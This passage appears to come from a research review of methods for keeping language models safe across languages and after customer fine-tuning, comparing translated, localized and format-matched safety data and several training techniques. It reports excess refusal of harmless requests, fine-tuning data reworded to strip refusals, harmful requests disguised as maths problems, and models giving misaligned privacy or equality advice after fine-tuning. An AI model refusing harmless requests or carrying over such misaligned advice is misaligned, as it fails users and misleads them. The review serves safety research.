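Urdu and Hausa were also among Shen and colleagues' low-resource languages. Llama's harmful-answer rate in Urdu fell by more than 90%, although the safety examples included no Urdu. Apertus improved less in Hausa and Zulu. In Yoruba, both models refused many more harmless requests after training, so part of the improvement there may come from a general tendency to refuse. Some of the figures for harmless requests are rough because they are based on fewer than 30 answers.

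These results rule out the strongest reading of the 2024 study, that safety training can do little for low-resource languages. Pretraining may still have played a role, because the newer models may have been trained on much more text in these languages. For another model in the same experiment, Olmo-3-7B, the rate of harmful answers in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though the training included Amharic. The model may have been too weak in Amharic to learn from the examples. It may also have begun to write answers coherent enough to count as harmful.

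In August 2026, Lemofouet and colleagues still described pretraining as the main bottleneck, but their review bases much of its argument on Shen and colleagues, so it adds little independent support. The experiments on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones provide better support, because the internal signal of harm was much weaker in Amharic than in Hindi. A customer can't change how much Amharic was in a model's pretraining data, but it can choose a model with better Amharic before paying for translations.

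### Translating the reasoning as well as the prompt

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and safety examples for them often include this reasoning, so a translator has to decide whether to leave it in English. Al Sahili, in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, compared the options in a five-week student project in January 2026. The project used STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 safety examples whose reasoning refers to safety policies, and a 1.5-billion-weight model that reasons in the user's language.

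GPT-4o mini translated the examples, and another model judged the answers. The table gives the safety rate (the share of harmful requests that received a safe answer), averaged across English, French, Spanish, Hindi and Thai. StrongREJECT and JBB are two sets of harmful requests.

| Training | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.374 | 0.570 |
| English examples | 0.660 | 0.754 |
| Translated prompts, English reasoning | 0.805 | 0.832 |
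| Translated prompts and reasoning | 0.826 | 0.842 |

Translating the prompts produced nearly all the improvement over English-only training, although Al Sahili emphasizes the benefit of translating the reasoning. On StrongREJECT, translated prompts raised the safety rate by 0.145, and translated reasoning added only 0.021, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance or to the judge. The ranking of the training methods also didn't hold for every language, with Hindi as an exception on JBB.

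The model trained on fully translated examples often did better than the English-trained one, even on English requests. Al Sahili suggests that seeing the same reasoning in several languages teaches a more general habit. As in RefusEU, more data could also explain the improvement. The write-up doesn't give the sizes of the translated sets, but they were up to five times as large as the English one if each language added its own copy of the 1,000 examples.

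The project is small, with one model, an automatic judge, no customer data and no test of excess refusal.

### Global and local harms in the Aya study

An earlier and larger experiment examined whether examples should also cover local harms. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, paid native speakers of eight languages to write 7,419 harmful prompts. The writers labeled each one as a global harm, which people anywhere would recognize, or a local harm, which requires knowledge of a culture or its history to recognize. One local prompt in Filipino asks why the Badjao, an Indigenous group that the education system has left out, should not go to school. Local harms made up about a third of the prompts, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

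The training experiments used English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. The researchers took 50 global and 50 local prompts that native speakers had supplied in each language, and used a language model to rephrase and vary them. Two models answered every prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. This produced 5,457 safety examples, and models wrote most of the text used for training.

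The researchers then fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight version of Cohere's Aya 23 model on three mixes:

| Safety share | Safety examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60,000 |
| 15% | 5,457 | 30,000 |
| 100% | 5,457 | 0 |

The 15% mix most closely resembles a customer's fine-tuning job, because it adds safety examples to ordinary data and starts from a model that can already follow instructions. But its safety examples covered every language in the test, and the experiment included no English-only version for comparison.

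With this mix, supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers reduced harmful answers on a translated test set by 56.6%, and supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO reduced them by 54.7%. The combination did slightly better on ordinary requests, where its answers beat the original model's 71% of the time, compared with 67.4% for supervised fine-tuning alone. DPO worked much worse without the supervised stage. Its answers to ordinary requests beat the original model's only 48% of the time, and its harmful-answer rate was 8 to 10 percentage points higher in all three mixes.

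The quality of the safe answers mattered too. Compared with supervised training on answers picked at random from each pair, training on the answers GPT-4 preferred gave harmful-answer rates 7.4 points lower in the 15% mix and 12.2 points lower in the 100% mix.

On the native speakers' own prompts, supervised training followed by DPO reduced harmful answers by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi, but by only 32.1% in French. Harmful answers to local prompts in French increased, and the researchers could not explain why.

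They then trained separate models with safety examples about global harms, local harms or both, again making up 15% of the training data. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers. The original model's rates, calculated from the published reductions, were about 26% for local prompts and 36% for global ones.

| Method | Test prompts | Trained on global harms | Trained on local harms | Trained on both |
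|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Local | 11.4% | 10.9% | 10.5% |
| Supervised, then DPO | Local | 10.7% | 7.6% | 10.6% |
| Supervised | Global | 12.7% | 11.0% | 12.6% |
| Supervised, then DPO | Global | 12.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

Training on global harms helped with local ones, and vice versa. A customer whose safety examples cover only global harms would therefore get a good deal of protection against local ones. Surprisingly, with DPO, training on local harms alone gave the best results even on global prompts, and adding global examples made the results worse. Aakanksha and colleagues call for further research into why. With supervised training, the differences were less than two percentage points.

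GPT-4 judged these answers more leniently than people did. In a sample, native speakers rated 56.7% of the original model's answers harmful, while GPT-4 rated 30.8% harmful. After supervised training followed by DPO, the figures were 30.5% and 14.4%. People and GPT-4 ranked the models in the same order, so the finding that training helped is sound, but the true rates of harm may be about twice those in the table. GPT-4 may also have missed more harm in answers to local prompts, which would distort the comparison between the two kinds of prompt.

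The experiment compares two kinds of harm, and native speakers wrote the original prompts for both. It therefore doesn't show how either set would have done against translations from English. The study is still sometimes read as evidence for writing examples locally rather than translating them, as in Peppin and colleagues' recommendation to use annotators from different cultures.

### Localized and translated examples since 2024

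Cohere's later work mostly examined how to combine training data and models. Peppin and colleagues report that merging a safety model with a general model usually worked better than training one model on mixed data. In a separate experiment, adding more languages to general preference data improved overall performance.

Neuwinger and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of local detail. They replaced the words that made an English prompt harmful with labeled blanks and translated the rest. They then filled the blanks in the new language, either with generic terms or with local groups, events or institutions from a "cultural card" that a language model had written for each language. Because both versions came from the same template, the researchers could test whether local references made a model more likely to answer.

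Localized prompts produced harmful answers less often than translated ones in five of seven models on one test set and six of seven on the other. Some localized prompts differed in wording, so the researchers ran a further test in twelve languages with the wording fixed. Apertus-8B answered 11.2% of the generic prompts and 13.1% of the localized ones, while Olmo-3.1-32B answered 14.0% of the generic prompts and 13.3% of the localized ones. These small differences fit Oppong and colleagues' finding that literal and localized prompts look almost the same inside a model.

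Fewer than half of the harmful requests that succeeded in at least one version succeeded in both, and Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that localized data reveals failures that translated data misses. This conclusion probably overstates the role of culture. They also found that models often answered a template with one generic term but refused it with another, so two sets of generic versions would also differ to some extent. Without a comparison between two such sets, it is unclear how many of the additional failures come from local references.

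The training data contained both translated and localized examples. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful-answer rate fell from 13.1% to 0.9% on localized prompts, and by a similar amount on translated ones. Localized harmful prompts were a small part of the supervised fine-tuning data (1.8% for Apertus). No version of the training mix left them out, so it is unclear how much they helped.

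A limited search in December 2026 found no experiment that trains one chat model on translated safety examples and another on an equal number of localized ones. The nearest comparisons involve guard models, separate classifiers that check a chat model's input or output. Lemofouet and colleagues report that the developers of LionGuard 2, a guard model for Singapore, found that simple translations in the training data made it less accurate. Its users mix English with local languages and slang, which a translation into standard Malay or Chinese would not reproduce.

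*CultureGuard* (2025) describes a cheaper way to localize safety data. Its developers adapted English examples to each culture, translated them with Google Translate, and then translated them back into English to check that each kept its safe or unsafe label. Lemofouet and colleagues report that the resulting guard model did better in languages other than English than models trained on directly translated data. But the developers also filtered the data for quality and added synthetic prompts designed to get around safeguards, so adaptation may account for only part of the advantage.

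Results from guard models also don't fully show what a chat model needs. A guard model has to label the text it receives, so unfamiliar slang can cause a mistake. A chat model may already have a general tendency to refuse, which examples of global harms can strengthen, as they did in the Aya study. A customer with a small budget can therefore more easily justify checking translations and correcting references to laws, institutions and helplines than commissioning a large local dataset, unless the customer's users face harms that English examples don't cover.

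## Training methods that need few translated answers

Translating a safety example means translating both the harmful request and the safe answer, and preference training also requires translating a harmful answer. Since 2025, researchers have tried to avoid much of this work by using a model's behavior in English to train its refusals in other languages. Their methods have greatly reduced harmful answers, even in some languages missing from the training data. But most of these methods require control over the training software, which customers of a fine-tuning service usually lack.

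### Mixing or merging in 2024

Earlier work used safe answers in every language. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared two ways of combining safety with general usefulness in the six training languages of the Aya study. One was that study's 15% safety mix. The other was merging, in which they trained one copy of Aya 23 only on safety examples and another only on ordinary data, then combined the weights of the two copies. The simplest way is a weighted average:

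θ_merged = α · θ_safety + (1 − α) · θ_general

They also tried SLERP, which blends the two sets of weights along a curve instead of a straight line, and TIES, which keeps only the larger changes and resolves conflicts between changes in opposite directions. The table shows the change in harmful answers relative to the original model, and how often a judge model rated the new model's answers to ordinary prompts as better.

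| Model | Supervised: harmful answers | Supervised: preferred | DPO: harmful answers | DPO: preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% safety mix | −56.6% | 67.4% | −54.7% | 71.0% |
| Safety examples only | −64.4% | 64.8% | −68.2% | 75.0% |
| Merged, weighted average | −49.1% | 76.0% | −48.6% | 75.0% |
| Merged, SLERP | −58.2% | 72.6% | −57.8% | 78.0% |
| Merged, TIES | −45.2% | 74.9% | −65.1% | 63.6% |

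Merging with SLERP did slightly better than mixing on safety and clearly better on ordinary prompts. Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that merging is the better approach, but with supervised training the other two merges in the table were less safe than the mix. With DPO, the model trained only on safety examples beat the mix on both measures, so the mix may have been a weak baseline. Merging also did not reduce the translation needed, because the safety examples still covered all six languages.

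### Matching the English reward gap

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, proposed using the model's own preference for safe answers in English as a target for other languages. They measure this preference with the reward gap. For a harmful request x in language t, with safe answer y⁺ and harmful answer y⁻, it is

RG_t = (1/|y⁺|) · log π(y⁺ | x) − (1/|y⁻|) · log π(y⁻ | x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. The gap is the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token. Dividing by length matters because a refusal is usually shorter than a harmful answer, and a short text has a higher total probability simply because it has fewer tokens.

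Zhao and colleagues measured the gap on 100 requests and their machine translations. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Language | Reward gap | Harmful-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% |

A gap of 1.58 means that the model assigned the safe answer about 4.9 times the per-token probability of the harmful one. In Swahili, the ratio was only 1.05. The gap is only a rough guide to safety, though, since Qwen2.5-7B had a larger gap in Swahili than in Bengali (0.20 against 0.14) but failed on more of the Swahili requests (98% against 69%). Splitting words into tokens may also shrink the gap in some languages, because the later fragments of a word are easy to predict whether the answer is safe or harmful.

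The training loss has two parts:

L = (β · RG_t − RG_en)² + ‖h_en − h_en,ref‖²

The first part is smallest when the gap in language t, scaled by a setting β, equals the English gap for the same request. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the English gap, so the target stays fixed during training. The second part penalizes changes in the model's hidden states for English requests, to preserve its existing abilities in English.

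The method still needs pairs of safe and harmful answers in each language, but only a small number. Zhao and colleagues machine-translated 100 English examples into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, giving 700 examples including the English originals. They compared their method with standard ones trained on the same examples. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B failed on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests translated by people. This measure, called the "attack success rate", counts both harmful and irrelevant replies as failures.

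| Training | Bengali | Swahili | Average of six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 37.8% | 31.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.8% | 39.4% | 22.3% |
| DPO | 22.9% | 37.1% | 14.7% |
| Reward-gap training | 12.4% | 10.8% | 6.0% |

The average for Gemma-2-9B fell from 11.0% to 6.8%, compared with 10.6% after DPO. Usefulness hardly changed. In the six target languages, Llama's score on a knowledge test fell from 45.4% to 44.7%, and its score on school mathematics rose from 40.1% to 44.7%.

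The method depends on good refusals in the source language. Using Llama's Swahili gap as the target instead of its English gap raised the average harmful-answer rate from 31.9% to 44.5%. For Qwen2.5, Chinese was a better source than English.

Other groups have had less success with reward-gap training, which is meant to leave English behavior intact. Bu and colleagues, whose own method is described next, tested it on Qwen2.5-7B and found that the share of harmful English requests the model handled safely fell from 93% to 81%. They caution that their training data may have been worse than the original data. But Zhao and colleagues had found the method robust to differences in translation quality, so poor data may not fully explain the drop.

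### Making translations look alike inside the model

*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs translated requests but only English answers. It trains the model on the English answers with a standard method such as DPO and adds a second loss that pushes the model to represent a request and its translations in the same way.

For each request, they take the hidden state at the last token in each of ten languages, pass it through a small trainable layer and scale the result to length 1. This gives ten lists of numbers, which they stack into a matrix. The matrix has ten singular values, s₁ to s₁₀, which measure how strongly the lists line up along each of ten perpendicular directions. If all ten lists point the same way, s₁ is √10, or about 3.16, and the others are zero. If the lists are all perpendicular to one another, every singular value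 is 1. The added loss falls as s₁ comes to dominate:

L_cons = −log [ exp(s₁/τ) / Σ exp(s_j/τ) ], summed over j = 1 to 10

L_total = L_English + λ · L_cons

Here τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between singular values, and λ sets the weight of the added loss.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a safe answer.

| Model and training | English | Swahili | Pashto | Kurdish | Average of ten languages |
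|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 93.3% | 6.1% | 21.1% | 12.2% | 59.6% |
| English DPO | 99.4% | 7.2% | 30.0% | 17.2% | 66.4% |
| English DPO with added loss | 99.4% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 97.2% | 95.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 95.6% | 94.4% | 41.1% | 18.9% | 81.8% |
| English DPO | 95.0% | 90.9% | 48.7% | 16.6% | 81.5% |
| English DPO with added loss | 98.3% | 95.6% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 96.8% |

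English examples alone did little for Kurdish in either model. The effect was much weaker than in RefusEU, perhaps because RefusEU started from models without refusals and tested only European languages. The added loss also helped in five languages absent from training, including Thai and Javanese. On MultiJail, Qwen's average harmful-answer rate in those languages was 8.1% originally, 3.6% after English DPO and 0.5% with the added loss.

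Knowledge scores in English stayed almost the same. Qwen's average score across other languages fell from 55.2% to 52.7%, while Gemma's rose from 49.3% to 54.6%. Bu and colleagues found that applying the loss at the final layer gave the best refusals, but applying it at a somewhat earlier layer better preserved Qwen's knowledge in other languages.

These knowledge tests don't measure whether the model now refuses harmless Kurdish requests that resemble harmful ones. The main results also don't show which language the model replies in. A model that treats a Kurdish request like its English translation and was trained only on English answers might refuse in English, as the small RefusEU model often seems to have done.

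### Separating harmful from harmless requests

Training a model to represent translations similarly does not directly train it to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability*, Shi, Han and Xiong (2026) found that harmful and harmless requests are closer together in the model's internal representations in low-resource languages than in English, and that languages where they were closer had higher harmful-answer rates. This agrees with the view that models recognize harm less well in these languages.

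For each training example, their method, SMO, compares the separation in English with that in the target language and uses the difference as the training signal. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced harmful answers in low-resource languages to nearly zero, and often to zero. Shi and colleagues report that general performance across languages remained strong. The abstract gives no figure for excess refusal.

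A related method trains refusals at the layers where a model's representation of meaning depends least on the input language. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *LASA* that it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average harmful-answer rate from 24.7% to 2.8%.

### Learning from the model's own English reasoning

The method in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* uses no prepared answers. It runs two copies of the same model, a "student" and a "teacher". The student receives only a harmful request in, for example, Bengali. The teacher receives the same request, its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training moves the student's token probabilities toward the teacher's, so the student learns to respond as the model would if it had the English version.

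At each position t in an answer, the loss compares the two copies' probabilities for the next token:

L = average over t of w_t · KL( p_student ‖ p_teacher )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The weight w_t gives more importance to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees:

w_t = c_t · (1 − p_student(y*_t))

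Here c_t measures the teacher's certainty from 0 to 1, and y*_t is the token the teacher finds most probable. If c_t is 0.9 and the student gives that token a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.72. If the student gives it 0.95 instead, the weight is 0.045. The method then rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the answer. The teacher's parameters stay frozen.

The researchers trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, but not Swahili, and tested on MultiJail in ten languages. The training answers can come from the student or the teacher. The table shows results for the version that uses the student's answers.

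| Model | Harmful answers, average | Harmful answers, Swahili | Multilingual knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.0% → 2.5% | 32.1% → 3.2% | 32.1% → 32.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.2% → 2.0% | 69.5% → 4.1% | 48.2% → 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3% → 5.9% | 99.1% → 33.3% | 58.3% → 58.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.7% → 10.0% | 94.9% → 67.6% | 64.7% → 66.8% |

The high Swahili rates for Qwen come mostly from garbled or irrelevant replies, which this study counts as failures. When Qwen3 was trained on the teacher's answers, its Swahili rate was 63.8%, with 57.1% of replies invalid and only 6.7% unsafe. For the original Qwen2.5-7B on the same Swahili requests, Bu and colleagues reported a rate of 30.8%, while this study found 99.1%, probably because they left out invalid replies. The two papers' results are therefore not directly comparable.

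The teacher's extra information mattered. Giving the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English request and the reasoning instruction lowered Llama-3-8B's knowledge score from 48.2% to 18.6%. With the English request but no reasoning instruction, the score was 30.3%.

The paper reports that producing answers costs nothing, compared with $1,200 for the preference data used by competing methods. This excludes the cost of translating the requests, which were already translated in XSafety. The method also needs a model that refuses reliably in English, because the same model acts as the teacher.

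### Updating only the weights involved in refusals

*Who Bridges Safety?* uses translated requests and translated safe answers, so it saves little on data, but it changes less than 1% of the model's weights. For each language, the researchers looked for neurons (the model's small computing units) that contributed to refusals but not to ordinary answers. They then linked two neurons in neighboring layers if both tended to activate together on harmful requests, or if changing the earlier one changed the later one. They call these links safety pathways.

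Some pathways were common to English and another language. Disabling these shared pathways in Llama-3.1-8B raised the harmful-answer rate from 31.4% to 52.7% on one test set, while disabling an equal number of random pathways changed almost nothing. The researchers therefore trained only the weights in the English safety pathways, which include the shared ones:

θ_new = θ − η · (m ⊙ ∇L)

∇L gives the direction in which changing each weight would raise the loss, and η sets the step size. The mask m is 1 for weights in the pathways and 0 for all others. Multiplying by the mask item by item (⊙) therefore leaves the weights outside the pathways unchanged.

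Across English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili, the average harmful-answer rate on MultiJail fell from 34.9% to 4.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 12.3% to 2.3% in Gemma-2-9B. With English training data alone, Gemma's rate fell to 3.9%. The researchers also trained Gemma five times, each time leaving out one language and then testing the model in that language. On average, the rate in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%, though Bengali improved less (13.0% to 7.3%). The results for Qwen3-8B are harder to use because the paper gives conflicting figures for the original model.

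The paper reports better safety than reward-gap training, but its figures for that method exactly match those Zhao and colleagues published. Those figures therefore seem to come from the earlier 700-example runs, so differences in training data may explain some of the advantage.

A fairer comparison is between the pathway method and other ways of training on the same data. An ordinary LoRA adapter did about as well in two of the three models. In tests covering more languages, Gemma's MultiJail rate was 2.5% with either method, and Llama's was 5.9% with LoRA and 5.0% with the pathway method. The pathway method preserved general ability better. With the pathway method, Llama's mathematics score went from 40.7% to 40.9% and its knowledge score from 51.9% to 51.4%, while LoRA noticeably reduced general ability in all three models.

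Excess refusal on XSTest fell from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama and from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3. The paper doesn't break these figures down by language, so it doesn't show whether the models refused harmless requests more often in Swahili than in English.

### What a customer could use

The methods differ in how much translation they save, and all of them need more than a file of training examples.

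| Method | Translated requests | Answers | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Yes | Safe answers in every language, plus harmful ones for DPO | Weights of both models |
| Reward-gap training | Yes | Safe and harmful, in every language (100 each) | Token probabilities, hidden states, custom loss |
| Consistency training | Yes | English only | Hidden states, custom loss |
| Self-distillation | Yes | None | Full token probabilities, custom loss |
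| Separation training (SMO) | Yes | Not stated in the abstract | Hidden states, custom loss |
| Safety pathways | Yes | Safe, in every language | Neuron activations, control over which weights change |

A developer could use any of these methods, and so could a customer that has the necessary engineers and trains a downloaded open model on its own machines. A customer that can only upload data to a service such as OpenAI's or Amazon's could not use any of them as published unless the service offered them.

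Such a customer could still submit the same kind of data for standard training. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, DPO on the 700 translated examples removed more than half of Llama's harmful answers but hardly helped in Swahili. The LoRA results from the pathway study are more encouraging because many services offer adapters and the training needs only requests and safe answers.

Distillation can also be done through training data alone. An older method, SDRRL, has the model answer in English, translates the answers and trains the model on them. In the self-distillation study, it reduced Llama-3-8B's average harmful-answer rate from 21.2% to 12.6%. But when Bu and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful English requests answered safely fell from 93% to 57%, and the model's English knowledge score fell from 76% to 32%. A customer who tried SDRRL would need to test the model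 in English as well as the target language.

The main results for merging, reward-gap training, consistency training, self-distillation and safety pathways all come from models that were not put through ordinary fine-tuning afterwards. The abstract for SMO doesn't describe a test after such fine-tuning either. The methods therefore improve the model that a customer starts from, but the results don't show whether the improvement would survive the customer's own fine-tuning. Applying a method after that fine-tuning would avoid this problem, but the researchers began with general-purpose models, so it is also unknown whether the methods would repair a customer's fine-tuned model without making it worse at the task it was trained for.

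## Generic safety examples and examples matched to the task

Even when a customer works only in English, its safety examples can look nothing like its users' requests. Most public safety examples are short, direct requests for help with something harmful, while a tutoring company's model receives word problems and a software firm's model receives code. Generic examples usually protect a fine-tuned model well against requests that resemble them, but less well against harmful requests in the style of the customer's task. They do little when fine-tuning has made the model give bad advice rather than fail to refuse harmful requests.

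### Harmful requests in the style of the task

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a public set of about 7,500 school mathematics problems. In some runs they added 2,483 generic safety examples that Bianchi and colleagues had published in 2023. The model trained on the mathematics problems six times and the safety examples once, so safety examples made up about 5% of what it trained on.

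The researchers then tested it with two sets of harmful requests. One set has 400 direct requests in much the same style as the safety examples. GPT-4 wrote the other set, which has 100 requests that begin like a GSM8K problem and end by asking for a social media post that encourages dangerous behavior, such as drunk driving. GPT-4 also scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

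The results varied with the prompt template, the fixed text that software puts around each user's request. The table covers a minimal template, one from the public instruction dataset Alpaca, and one with a safety prompt (an instruction to be helpful but safe). Each row uses the same template in training and testing.

| Template | Harmful requests | Original model | After mathematics only | After mathematics and safety examples |
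|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Direct | 2.75% | 11.00% | 0.25% |
| Minimal | Mathematics-style | 4% | 22% | 14% |
| Alpaca | Direct | 4.75% | 46.42% | 1.25% |
| Alpaca | Mathematics-style | 4% | 41% | 13% |
| Safety prompt | Direct | 0.75% | 15.75% | 2.50% |
| Safety prompt | Mathematics-style | 0% | 38% | 12% |

With the safety examples, the models answered at most 2.5% of direct requests but 12% to 14% of the mathematics-style ones. The request at the end of each mathematics-style problem came from another set of direct requests, and none of these models' answers to that set scored a 5. The mathematical wording, rather than the kind of harm, therefore seems to have made the difference. However, each result with safety examples comes from a single run, and the mathematics-style set covers only one kind of harm.

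Changing the template after training also helped. When Lyu and colleagues trained with the minimal template and added the safety prompt only for testing, the model answered 5% of the mathematics-style requests without safety examples and 4% with them. Without safety examples, this change lowered its score on ordinary mathematics from 33.4% to 30.0%. Whether the model answers these requests seems to depend partly on the format it saw in training. But a new template is not enough by itself, since a model trained on the safety examples with the minimal template answered 28% of these requests when tested with the Alpaca template.

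### Safety examples in the customer's format

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tried to close this gap in *Do as I Do (Safely)* by changing the safety examples. Their method, Paraphrase, gives another language model some of the customer's data and has it rewrite each generic safety example in the same format and style. The harmful subjects stay general, so the new examples match the customer's data only in form.

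In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on PIQA, a public set of questions about everyday physical tasks. They used the standard version and three reworded versions that a malicious customer could use to weaken refusals while the data still looked harmless. Safety examples made up 10% of the training data. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

| Version of the customer's data | No safety examples | Generic examples | Examples in the customer's format |
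|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.19% | 0% | 0% |
| Reworded, version 1 | 55.96% | 23.85% | 0% |
| Reworded, version 2 | 29.42% | 0% | 0% |
| Reworded, version 3 | 28.27% | 12.12% | 0% |

Safety examples in the customer's format also worked in smaller numbers. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, making them 1% of the training mix usually brought the harmful-answer rate below 5%. For one reworded version, generic safety examples never brought the rate below 40%, even when they made up half of the mix.

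In the standard version, however, fine-tuning had hardly weakened the refusals, so there was almost nothing to repair. Eiras and colleagues found the same with six other public task datasets and concluded that honest customers are unlikely to make a model harmful by accident. Their evidence for matching the format therefore comes mainly from manipulated data.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, dispute the conclusion about honest customers. They fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks and found much more damage at a higher learning rate (the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights). The higher rate also usually gave better task results, so an honest customer might well choose it. They suggest the earlier work used cautious settings and a model with unusually strong refusals.

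They also compared generic and rewritten examples on these ordinary tasks, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. The safety examples come from Aegis, a public collection. The table gives average harmful-answer rates on three test sets.

| Model | Task | No safety examples | Generic examples | Examples in the customer's format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | School mathematics | 31.0% | 5.4% | 4.1% |
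| Llama-3-8B | Programming | 28.5% | 21.8% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Translation | 14.0% | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Average of seven tasks | 20.2% | 7.5% | 6.1% |
| Mistral-7B | School mathematics | 90.3% | 27.9% | 15.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Programming | 81.9% | 80.7% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Translation | 67.5% | 66.7% | 64.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Average of seven tasks | 78.8% | 37.8% | 30.1% |

On average, rewriting the safety examples to match the task helped, but much less than adding safety examples at all. In programming and translation, neither generic nor rewritten examples helped these two models much. One reason may be that short refusals contribute little to the loss compared with long code or translations if the software averages the loss over tokens. The third model, Qwen2.5-7B, was an exception in programming, where generic examples cut the rate from 20.7% to 3.2% and rewritten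 ones only to 18.6%.

All the harmful requests in these tests were generic too. Lyu and colleagues tested requests in the style of the customer's task, but neither of these studies did. Safety examples in the same format might help most with such requests.

### Acceptable answers in the wrong setting

A fine-tuned model can also do harm even if it refuses every request it should. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn an acceptable way of answering in one setting and apply it in another where it is wrong. For example, researchers should usually keep their raw data so that others can check the results, but an app that keeps everything it records may violate its users' privacy.

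For each of three training settings, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 1,000 questions with acceptable answers and 1,000 test questions about a related setting where the same behavior would be wrong. The researchers removed the few training answers, generally under 1%, that a judge model classified as misaligned. They then fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights each. The judge scored the models' answers to the test questions from 0 to 100, and a score of 70 or more counted as misaligned. The table gives the range across the four models.

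| Training setting | Test setting | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal breeding, where selection by sex is normal | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Research data and open-source code, which people should keep and share | Personal data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Factual accounts of risky acts, such as boxing or combat | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

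The effect was smallest for the Llama models on physical safety, where they had already given many bad answers and got worse by at most 6.3 percentage points.

In one training example, the answer advises a wildlife survey to preserve its full sound recordings. A test question asks whether a smart-home service should get consent before keeping background sounds. Llama-3-8B recommended consent before fine-tuning, but afterwards it advised keeping the raw recordings, partly because they can reveal when people are at home. It also said the homeowner should control the archive, so the answer is poor privacy advice rather than help with a crime. The judge gave the answer a score of 78.

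This damage was mostly confined to the related setting. For example, models trained on animal breeding gave somewhat worse answers about privacy, but at most 8.9% of those answers were misaligned. On three broader tests, the rate was at most 6.2% for every model, so a customer who ran only general tests could easily miss the problem. However, those broader tests consist mostly of harmless questions, so they don't show whether the models still refused harmful ones.

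Bakman and colleagues then added generic safety examples to the training data, using either 500 to 4,000 from a public collection or the 2,483 that Lyu and colleagues had used. Neither set reliably reduced misaligned answers about privacy. The rate of these answers stayed high even with four generic examples for every ordinary one, and it did not fall steadily as more were added. Results in the other two settings were similar, apart from modest improvements in a few cases.

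Examples from the affected setting worked far better. Fifty good answers to privacy questions, less than 5% of the mix, brought the rate back to its original level. For equal treatment, 25 were enough. For physical safety, the Qwen models needed 50 and the Llama models 10. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote these questions together with the test questions, although no question was in both groups. A customer whose examples were less like its users' questions might need more.

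The researchers' explanation starts from how a model represents a question. Suppose that a layer multiplies a question's hidden state h by its weights W, and that fine-tuning changes those weights by ΔW. The layer's output then changes by

h(W + ΔW) − hW = hΔW

If two questions have similar hidden states, their outputs shift in similar ways, even if one is about recordings of birds and the other about recordings of a family. The model can then respond to the second question with the behavior it learned from the first.

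Their measurements fit this account. In the original models, before fine-tuning, training and test questions had much more similar hidden states than training and unrelated questions did. Adding the training questions' average shift to the test questions in these models produced significantly more misaligned answers than adding a random shift. When the researchers reduced the similarity during fine-tuning, misaligned answers became less common in most cases. This result is harder to interpret because the models also learned the training answers less well (a loss of 1.32, compared with 0.94 in ordinary fine-tuning), and weaker learning could itself reduce the carry-over.

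The same account may explain why generic examples had so little effect. A request for malware presumably produces a quite different hidden state from a question about consent, so learning to refuse the first hardly changes the answer to the second. The internal directions for the three kinds of misaligned answer were also nearly perpendicular to one another, which suggests that the models had no single harmful tendency that generic examples could suppress.

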